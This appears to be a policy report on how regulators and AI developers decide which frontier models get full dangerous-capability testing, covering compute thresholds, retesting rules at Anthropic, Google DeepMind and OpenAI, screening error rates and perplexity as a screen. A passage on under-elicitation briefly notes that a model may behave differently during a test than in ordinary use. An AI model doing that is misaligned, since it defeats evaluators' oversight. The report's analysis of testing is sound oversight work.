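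A safety margin of this kind works only while the gains stay within it. The UK AI Security Institute found that higher caps on computing use changed what agents could do (see section 1), which suggests that a model may fall on either side of a danger level depending on the user's budget. Training compute is known when training ends, but users can raise their spending as long as the model is available. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used to run a model, but this would be hard to apply before release because the developer would have to guess how much the most determined user will spend.

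*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as one of several gaps in training thresholds. Two others are distillation and fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. The section on updates and distilled copies covers both.

### How rising efficiency moves a capability below the line

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish this from evasion because it happens across the whole field, even if no one is trying to avoid a rule. Both make a fixed compute threshold less reliable for identifying dangerous models.

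As an illustration, if training efficiency tripled every year, a capability that needs C operations today would need C/3 in one year and C/9 in two. The number of operations needed would fall below 10^25 after log(C / 10^25) / log 3 years.

| Compute needed today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Falls below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^23 | about 8 months |
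| 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 2 years 1 month |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | about 4 years 2 months |

If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU threshold would select every model with that ability for about two years. After that, developers could build models with the ability while staying below the threshold. The length of this period depends on how fast training efficiency is assumed to improve. It would be about three years and four months if efficiency doubled each year, and about 17 months if efficiency rose fivefold each year.

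The example oversimplifies by treating efficiency as a single number. A new training method may help a lot with mathematics and very little with biology, so the compute needed to reach different dangerous capabilities would fall below the threshold at different times.

The threshold would still have selected the first model with the ability, and Transformer defends it only for that purpose. Transformer leaves open what to do when the ability spreads to smaller models. These later models also matter for testing, because some will be open-weight models whose developers may have done little to prevent misuse.

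In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects that frontier capabilities will usually be widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Such models could still take more than the EU figure of 10^25 operations to train, but some probably take less. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates that the Chinese open models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, less than a third of the EU figure.

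One remedy is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. On the assumption above, the EU figure would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years to correspond to the same level of ability. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves, and perhaps more slowly, because society may learn to cope with models of a given ability. A lower threshold also covers more small developers and gives the regulator more models to oversee.

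### How many models a fixed line selects

Some capable models fall below the compute threshold, but a growing number exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will. Kumar and Manning projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They divided that amount among models of different sizes, in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

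The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two columns for fixed lines are running totals at the end of each year, and the last column counts only the models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Released that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
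| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count from April 2025 of about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, two of them with more than 10^26. Epoch AI had counted 24 above 10^25 at the end of 2024, so about six more had appeared in three and a half months. At that pace there would have been about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches the median forecast.

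That is encouraging, but it covers only a few months. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. However, they had used data from those same years to build the method, which weakens the support this test provides. The forecast also depends on how companies divide their computing power. If they use more of it to run models for customers or conduct experiments, there will be fewer large training runs.

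The EU may have to deal with fewer than 165 models, because some will never be sold in Europe. The number could also be higher, because Kumar and Manning left out models that other companies have modified, and their database tends to miss less prominent models.

The forecast counts models, so it can't be compared directly with the 5 to 15 companies that the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter had in mind. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028. That would be about three per company if 15 companies released them all, which is quite plausible, but nearly ten per company if only five did. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, so the chairs' range may well be too low.

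The workload would be heavy whichever companies were responsible. Forty-eight models a year is four a month. At that rate, full testing on the EU's four specified risks would occupy about fifteen teams, as estimated in section 1. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of new models in 2028 only to about 34.

### A line that moves with the largest run

A regulator could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months and apply the rule to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that such a rule would cover a steady number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. Under section 1's assumptions, about five teams could test 15 models.

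Some of that steadiness comes from the forecast's assumption that the largest run's share of all training compute stays within the same range each year. Under that assumption, growth in total compute barely affects how many models come close to the largest. That count can change if the share does. For 2024, the forecast estimates 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest model in the data that year was GPT-4o, which accounted for only about a tenth of the compute.

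A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the number of models selected for testing manageable, but it stops covering any given capability sooner than a fixed threshold does. In the earlier example, an ability needs 10^26 operations today and efficiency triples each year. Suppose the largest run today also uses 10^26 operations and grows fourfold a year, about the rate that Heim and Koessler report for past training runs. The moving threshold starts at 10^25 and rises fourfold a year, while the compute needed for the ability falls by two-thirds a year. The ability therefore falls below the moving threshold after about 11 months, compared with 25 months for the fixed one. After that, new models can have the ability without being selected for testing, even if it is dangerous in itself.

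One very large run can also distort a threshold that moves with the largest model's compute. The largest model isn't always the best, as GPT-4.5 showed. If OpenAI had trained its next model with less than a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, the rule would not have covered it. The developer of a borderline model would also need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret. A regulator that receives notifications could publish the current figure without naming the company, though developers would still have trouble planning a run months ahead.

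The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so Heim and Koessler read it as aiming at a moving set of models and infer that the compute threshold should follow the frontier. They also think that even if an automatic rule sets the threshold, regulators should be free to change it as they learn which models are risky. The Act allows changes for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and Heim and Koessler find the mention of hardware confusing. Cheaper chips let more companies reach the threshold, but they don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations any more capable.

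The cutoff in Hooker's percentile rule also moves over time. She compares it to the EU's poverty threshold, which is 60% of median income and rises as people earn more. The rule would give testers a predictable number of models only if everyone agreed which models to rank. The index used in section 1 covers about 48 models a year, so the top 5 to 10% would be two to five models. If the ranking included every model uploaded to a public website, the same percentage could select thousands.

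## When do developers judge a new model different enough to test again?

The laws in section 2 compare each model with a fixed number. In their own safety policies, the largest developers instead compare a new model with one they have already examined, and they look closely again if the difference seems big enough. The developer judges the size of the difference and, as noted in section 1, usually does the new testing itself. Outsiders take part only if further conditions are met.

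### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to repeating its tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer trains a model with twice as many operations as the previous one, using methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. Measuring effective compute avoids part of the problem that GPT-5 posed for rules based on raw compute, because better methods count toward the total. Gains from fine-tuning and new tools are harder to convert into compute, so Anthropic counted those in months.

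The early policy also had a safety margin. Anthropic's tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the danger level even if the company scaled it up sixfold, so a retest after a fourfold increase would come before the margin ran out.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed its rule to require a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in the risky areas or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. (Other sections cover automated first-stage tests and how Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1.) The rule stayed in place through two small revisions until February 2026, when a new policy replaced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

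### Why the interval doubled

After reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The company disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some of those evaluations also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month cycle had pushed teams into frequent evaluations, which left less room for thorough ones and for developing better methods.

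Anthropic's argument for testing less often but more thoroughly is reasonable, since a weak test can greatly understate a model's abilities. A quarterly test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a half-yearly test that finds it, because the failed test also reassures people. But Anthropic could have hired more evaluators, or kept light tests every three months and added a deep one every six. It also relaxed its safety margin in the same revision. It had found that it couldn't confidently predict how a model would perform after a sixfold scale-up, so it replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates, and the new interval no longer had to fit inside a stated margin.

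### How long a fourfold step takes

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, it quadruples in about 6.1 months (12 × log 4 / log 15).

On these figures, effective compute roughly doubles in three months and rises 3.9-fold in six. The 2023 time limit would have required a retest after each doubling, long before compute reached the fourfold trigger. From October 2024, the time limit and the fourfold trigger would have been reached at about the same time. The sixfold margin would have lasted about eight months, less than two months longer than a six-month testing interval.

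The efficiency figure is the least certain part of this. The table assumes that compute always grows fivefold a year. Its last two columns are for one hypothetical model, finished four months after the developer's last full assessment. That model uses 2.5 times as much compute as the one assessed then.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly rise in effective compute | Time to a fourfold rise | Rise for the imaginary model | Full assessment? |
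|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 7.2 months | 3.1× | No |
| 3× | 15× | 6.1 months | 3.6× | No |
| 5× | 25× | 5.2 months | 4.3× | Yes |
| 10× | 50× | 4.3 months | 5.4× | Yes |

The estimate of how fast efficiency is rising has little effect on the average time between tests. Assuming that efficiency rises tenfold each year rather than doubling changes that average by only three months. But the estimate can determine whether a particular model gets a full assessment. The imaginary model gets one if its developer believes efficiency is rising fivefold a year, but not if the developer believes it is rising threefold.

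The developer makes that estimate, and outsiders can't easily check it. They can sometimes guess at a model's training compute from the chips a company owns, but training methods are among a developer's most closely held secrets. A company under pressure to release a model can get the answer it wants without lying, by choosing the lower of two defensible figures.

A rule that requires testing after a fixed number of months also becomes weaker as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace of progress raises that growth to about 81-fold a year. With tests every six months, effective compute would triple between tests at the original pace. At the doubled pace it would grow about ninefold, more than twice the increase that used to require a new assessment.

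### What replaced the rule in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the fourfold figure. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a new public model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that significantly raises the risks of misalignment or automated research. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives a numerical threshold for "significantly".

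The new arrangement is stricter in one respect, because a report must eventually cover every public model, although Anthropic may group similar ones together. Under the old rule, a public model that fell short of the threshold could go without a full assessment. Since July, a report need only describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that cut-off could be on sale for about seven months before a report covers it.

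Anthropic has also changed the baseline. In version 3.0 it compared a new model with those in the latest Risk Report. In version 3.4 it compares the model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a release. Suppose four releases in a row each have 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The fourth would have about five times the effective compute of the model in the last Risk Report, but only 1.5 times that of the model in the latest system card. Compared with the models in system cards, none of the four might count as a significant jump. The half-yearly report limits how far this can go, but at the current pace several models can come out in half a year. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 followed 48 days later.

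Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition between developers, not testing schedules. It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal EA Forum post supporting the update, expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly argued that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried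 that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

The reply is fair, but a numerical limit also makes it clear when a company has exceeded it. When Anthropic ran three days late in 2024, it could report the overrun and everyone could understand it. "Significantly more capable" provides no comparable way to measure a breach. The vague standard gives the company room to use good judgement, but it also leaves no one able to show that the company misused that discretion.

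### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

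The rationale is that outsiders can check a fully published report for themselves. They can check its reasoning, but they need access to the model to check its measurements.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in Anthropic's oversight, has been able to request a review even when these conditions are not met. The Trust had not done so when the August Risk Report appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed this out and urged the Trust to ask next time. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company.

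External review differs from external testing because the policy doesn't entitle reviewers to run the model. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. They may disagree publicly, but if an internal test was weak, they could have only its write-up to criticize.

#### The research threshold

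Much depends on the research threshold, which Anthropic keeps revising. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July Anthropic has considered the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within five times what the people cost.
- It observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The doubling must plausibly owe a lot to automation, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

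Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

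A compulsory review could have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which in Anthropic's illustration is the difference between effective compute growing 76-fold and 81-fold in a year. No one can measure effective compute that precisely, so under such a sharp threshold, whoever rounds the number would decide whether a review is required.

#### The November determination

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

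Both statements can be true, but together they leave it unclear whether the review condition is met. The condition applies to a report that covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic has placed its research programme past the threshold without naming any such model. It could argue that the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, covers no highly capable model and so needs no compulsory review. That would be awkward to defend, because Anthropic's listed plans for this threshold include Risk Reports "subject to external review". Version 3.4, which Zinner still cited as the policy two days after the filing, doesn't settle the question.

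#### Reviews without an obligation

In practice, Anthropic has gone beyond its minimum. It gave METR non-public material on its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) published the review in May and expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

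External reviewers have had different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redacted nothing. For a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR received internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

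Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That is plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, though a smaller one than seeing the evidence would be.

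In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further. It announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. This could give outsiders much closer access to the models than the review condition would. The access doesn't depend on a jump in capability, and if it is continuous, Anthropic would mostly not need to decide when to call in testers, at least for whatever its evaluators have time to examine.

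### A wait after each advance

At the end of November Anthropic added another rule that depends on judging how far a new model has advanced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, set out principles for AI legislation and the steps the company is taking towards them. One step is that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

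*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and that no one outside the company can confirm that a pause took place. Embedded evaluators might be able to confirm a pause if they see enough of the company's internal work.

Two weeks is also short for testing, since it is half the 20 business days in the EU's Code. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. That would be long enough for two or three consecutive tests of 20 business days, if testers get access during the wait.

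### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's first testing thresholds were similar to Anthropic's. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a sixfold rise takes about eight months, so the three-month limit would normally have triggered testing first. To catch risks between rounds, the company planned "early warning" tests that would raise an alert while a model was still some way short of a dangerous capability.

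Later versions dropped the numbers. Under the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind assesses risk when it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version of that model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. It may ask outside evaluators for another opinion on how close a model is to a dangerous level.

OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, went the same way. A draft from December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, which would happen about every three months at the same growth rate. In the version of April 2025 there is no multiple. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards reports don't address. It gives these examples:

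- every frontier model it plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones that only its own staff use
- an existing model under new conditions that make the earlier reports out of date, such as a release of its weights
- small updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability

OpenAI's list is the broadest of the three because it includes changes in how people can use a model, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI can't know that a small update is unexpectedly capable until it has tested it, so the last example on the list works only if the company also runs some simpler test on every update.

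OpenAI works with third-party evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, suitable evaluators are available, and the work is feasible. A developer that decides under its own policy that a new model is too small an advance to test again can do nothing, while one that wants the EU Code's exemption for similar models has to justify it.

| Policy | What sets off a new assessment | What it starts | When outsiders take part |
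|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Full internal assessment | Anthropic seeks expert input on its assessments |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months; sooner for a "significantly more capable" model | A published risk analysis by Anthropic | Compulsory review if the report covers a model past the research threshold and is significantly redacted, or if the Trust asks |
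| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First release of a frontier model; later versions with a material gain | Internal risk assessment | If the company wants further evidence |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Internal capability tests | If the company wants deeper tests and finds them feasible |

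## Can a short capability test decide which models get a full one?

A developer that thinks its new model is no great advance on the last one can check with a short test. In two-stage testing, every model is first given a capability screen, and any model that scores above a set alert level then gets a full evaluation. Cancer screening works similarly, in that many people have a quick scan and only those with a suspicious result have a biopsy.

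The screen has to put the dangerous models above the alert level and most of the others below it, at a small fraction of the cost of a full test. It can do this without measuring danger accurately. Anthropic's former "notably more capable" rule was partly a two-stage rule, because the company compared models on automated tests in risky areas before deciding whether to assess them fully.

### Screens in the EU Code, at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind

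The European Commission's Code of Practice starts with the light tests described in section 1. Signatories must justify their trigger points for these tests in a written safety framework and notify the EU's AI Office of the framework. Under Measure 1.2, test results, monitoring after release and information about serious incidents can each lead to a full assessment, but no set score makes one compulsory.

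A low score doesn't excuse a model from the full assessment. Signatories must carry one out before they put the model on the market, though they can reuse earlier work that still applies. The EU's light tests therefore affect when a full assessment happens more than whether it happens. If a light test misses a dangerous ability during training, the company should still find it before release, but its own staff may have been using the model in the meantime. (The Code uses a separate benchmark comparison to excuse "similarly safe" models from outside evaluation, which the section on updates covers.)

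OpenAI can use screening results alone to decide whether a model gets full testing. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the first stage consists of "scalable evaluations", automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a danger level. The second stage consists of "deep dives", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and evaluations by independent testers.

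The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. If no score crosses its threshold, the committee may conclude that the model is below the danger level and recommend nothing further. If a score does cross, the committee can ask for a deep dive or accept the result and recommend safeguards straight away. Skipping the deep dive saves time on plainly dangerous models, which need safeguards more than another test. But OpenAI brings in outside evaluators of a model's capabilities when it wants deeper testing, so without a deep dive, those evaluators may never test the model.

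These details may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its rules. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a simpler check before the short capability test. After a round of post-training on a later version of a model, the company looks at facts such as the version's origin, size and general benchmark scores to see whether its abilities have grown materially since the last full assessment. It may then run lightweight versions of its "early warning evaluations" to confirm that the version is still below the danger levels. The framework requires a full assessment only if the version has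 made material gains and the company believes that they could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model might reach one of these levels before the next full assessment. The thresholds serve the same purpose as the fourfold and sixfold compute margins in section 4, but they use evaluation results and expert judgement instead of compute. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if it sees a need.

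### What a strict or a loose screen costs

Suppose developers release 40 models in a year and six need full testing. These numbers and the error rates that follow are invented.

Suppose 6 of 40 models need a full test. A fairly strict screen that flags 80% of those 6 and 15% of the other 34 would correctly flag 0.80 × 6 = 4.8 models on average and wrongly flag 0.15 × 34 = 5.1. Testers would run about 10 full tests and miss 1.2 models that need one. Lowering the alert threshold might raise the two rates to 95% and 40%. The screen would then flag 5.7 + 13.6 = 19.3 models and miss 0.3.

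The last column of the table uses section 1's figure of 20 business days for each of four risks, and assumes that a team works 250 days a year.

| Rule | Models caught | False alarms | Full tests | Misses | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen | 4.8 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 1.2 | About 3 |
| Loose screen | 5.7 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 0.3 | About 6 |
| Full test for every model | 6 | 34 | 40 | 0 | About 13 |

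The screening itself costs little. If each screen takes a team two days, all 40 take 80 days, as long as one full test.

Each further catch takes more tests than the last. The strict screen needs about two full tests for every model it catches. Moving to the loose screen adds 9.4 tests and catches 0.9 more models, or about ten tests per extra catch. Going from there to testing every model would take 69 tests per extra catch. So the loose screen is worth having if one miss would do more harm than ten or so unnecessary tests, which add up to a little over three years of one team's work. That much work seems justified for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

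A looser screen helps only if testers have enough staff to follow up the extra alerts. If they can run only ten full tests a year and choose at random from the 19 models the loose screen flags, they will catch about three of the six and miss the other three, which is two and a half times as many misses as with the strict screen. They could instead test the ten models with the highest scores, but the strict screen would have flagged most of those anyway.

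An average of 1.2 misses also doesn't show how often at least one model gets through. If errors on the six models are independent, the strict screen misses at least one model in 74% of years and the loose screen in 26%. Real errors probably cluster, because a screen that doesn't test for a skill will miss every model that has it.

The share of full tests that find little depends on how many models need testing. If only two of the 40 did, the strict screen would flag 1.6 of them along with 5.7 others, and nearly four out of five full tests would find little. After a run of clean reports, developers and testers might want to raise the alert level, even though the screen was working as designed.

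OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision and recall. Recall is the share of models needing attention that a test flags, which in the example is 80% for the strict screen and 95% for the loose one. Precision is the share of flagged models that needed attention, which is 48% for the strict screen and 30% for the loose one. Changing the alert level improves one but worsens the other, and only a better test can improve both. To estimate recall, testers have to run full tests on some models that the screen cleared. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its scalable evaluations, and these would provide the evidence needed to estimate recall if they included low-scoring models.

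### Astra's two stages

OpenAI followed the two-stage pattern closely with Astra, then an unreleased model. In August 2026 it disclosed that Astra's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cyber security, the higher of its two danger levels. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

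"Cannot rule out" is a low threshold for raising an alarm, because it flags a model unless the evidence clears it. OpenAI paused some work after the first finding, before the second stage was over, and Axios reported in mid-August that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. A false alarm would have delayed the company's research by weeks and wasted testers' time. This alarm was correct, but a single case can't show how often such alarms are wrong.

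### Quick tests understate ability

A short test tends to underrate a model, because drawing out a model's full ability takes the time that the test is meant to save. Suppose a model solves hacking tasks on one attempt in ten. A test that allows one attempt per task would measure a success rate of 10%. But an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked may try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Anthropic's rushed evaluations of 2024, described in section 4, had this gap.

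Under-elicitation is more harmful in a screen than in a full test. A model that a screen underrates may not be tested further, while a full test that underrates it still produces a detailed report that experts can question.

If a short test underestimated every model by the same amount, testers could lower the alert level by that amount. But the error probably varies between models. A model that has learned to work for hours with software tools may gain much more from a large budget than one that answers immediately, so a short test could rank the two in the wrong order. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, which can mislead testers in either the short test or the full one.

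The companies acknowledge this problem in their policies. OpenAI tries to approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of the model. It uses the strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that gives a model tools and organises its work. If it plans to release the weights, it should also fine-tune the model, since an adversary could do so. Even then, it treats any one-time result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because elicitation techniques keep improving. Automation may help, since engineers can build a good test set-up once and run it on many models, although a set-up tuned to one model may not suit the next.

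Google DeepMind tries to test models with the tools and computing time that other people are likely to add. It notes that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company puts into assessing the risk. The exception is automated AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does and also uses evidence of how much its own research is speeding up.

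One remedy is to set the alert level well below the point of danger. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend safety margins wide enough to cover the uncertainty in estimating and reducing risk, and favor caution when data are scarce. Like the loose screen in the example, a wider margin requires more testers.

### Can a general score stand in for a danger test?

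The easiest screen would use a number that developers already have, and perplexity is the leading candidate. It measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that come next, its log-perplexity is −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n, which is the same as the loss in section 3. A lower value means better prediction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities its models give to the correct next tokens has risen from 37% to more than 45%.

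In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wants common limits that developers would not cross until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared capability thresholds. Crossing a shared threshold could trigger external testing, though neither proposal sets such a rule.

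Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured how perplexity relates to ability in 19 open-weight reasoning models. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and about a trillion parameters. Ivanov calculated the perplexity of each model's base version, the one that exists before post-training, on material newer than any of the models' training data. A linear formula then predicted each finished model's score on Epoch AI's index, which section 1 used, from its log-perplexity and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.90).

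That is a close fit, but it probably overstates how well perplexity would work as a screen. The models differed enormously in size, and ranking an 8-billion-parameter model against a trillion-parameter one is much easier than ranking two flagships. Even with an R² of 0.90, the typical error is about a third as large as the spread of the scores (the square root of 0.10 is 0.32), and models close to the alert level are the hardest to screen. Ivanov also tested the formula on the same 19 models used to fit it, so its predictions for new models would probably be worse.

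The formula depends heavily on the release date. Among models with equal perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving. At 6.9 points a year, after about 16 months a fixed perplexity threshold would start clearing models nine points better than those it cleared at first, which is about the gap between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5. Whoever sets the threshold would have to keep tightening it, as with a compute threshold. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend also holds for closed frontier models.

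OpenAI's own figures suggest that a screen based on perplexity alone can miss large gains in capability. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, though they came out almost three years apart. Such a screen would have treated them as near equals and ignored nearly everything that OpenAI had gained from post-training and reasoning. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges among the measure's limits that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

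Comparisons between companies are even harder. Developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. A regulator could solve part of this by supplying the test text. However, Ivanov notes that a developer might find ways to make its model's perplexity artificially high. In the extreme case, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

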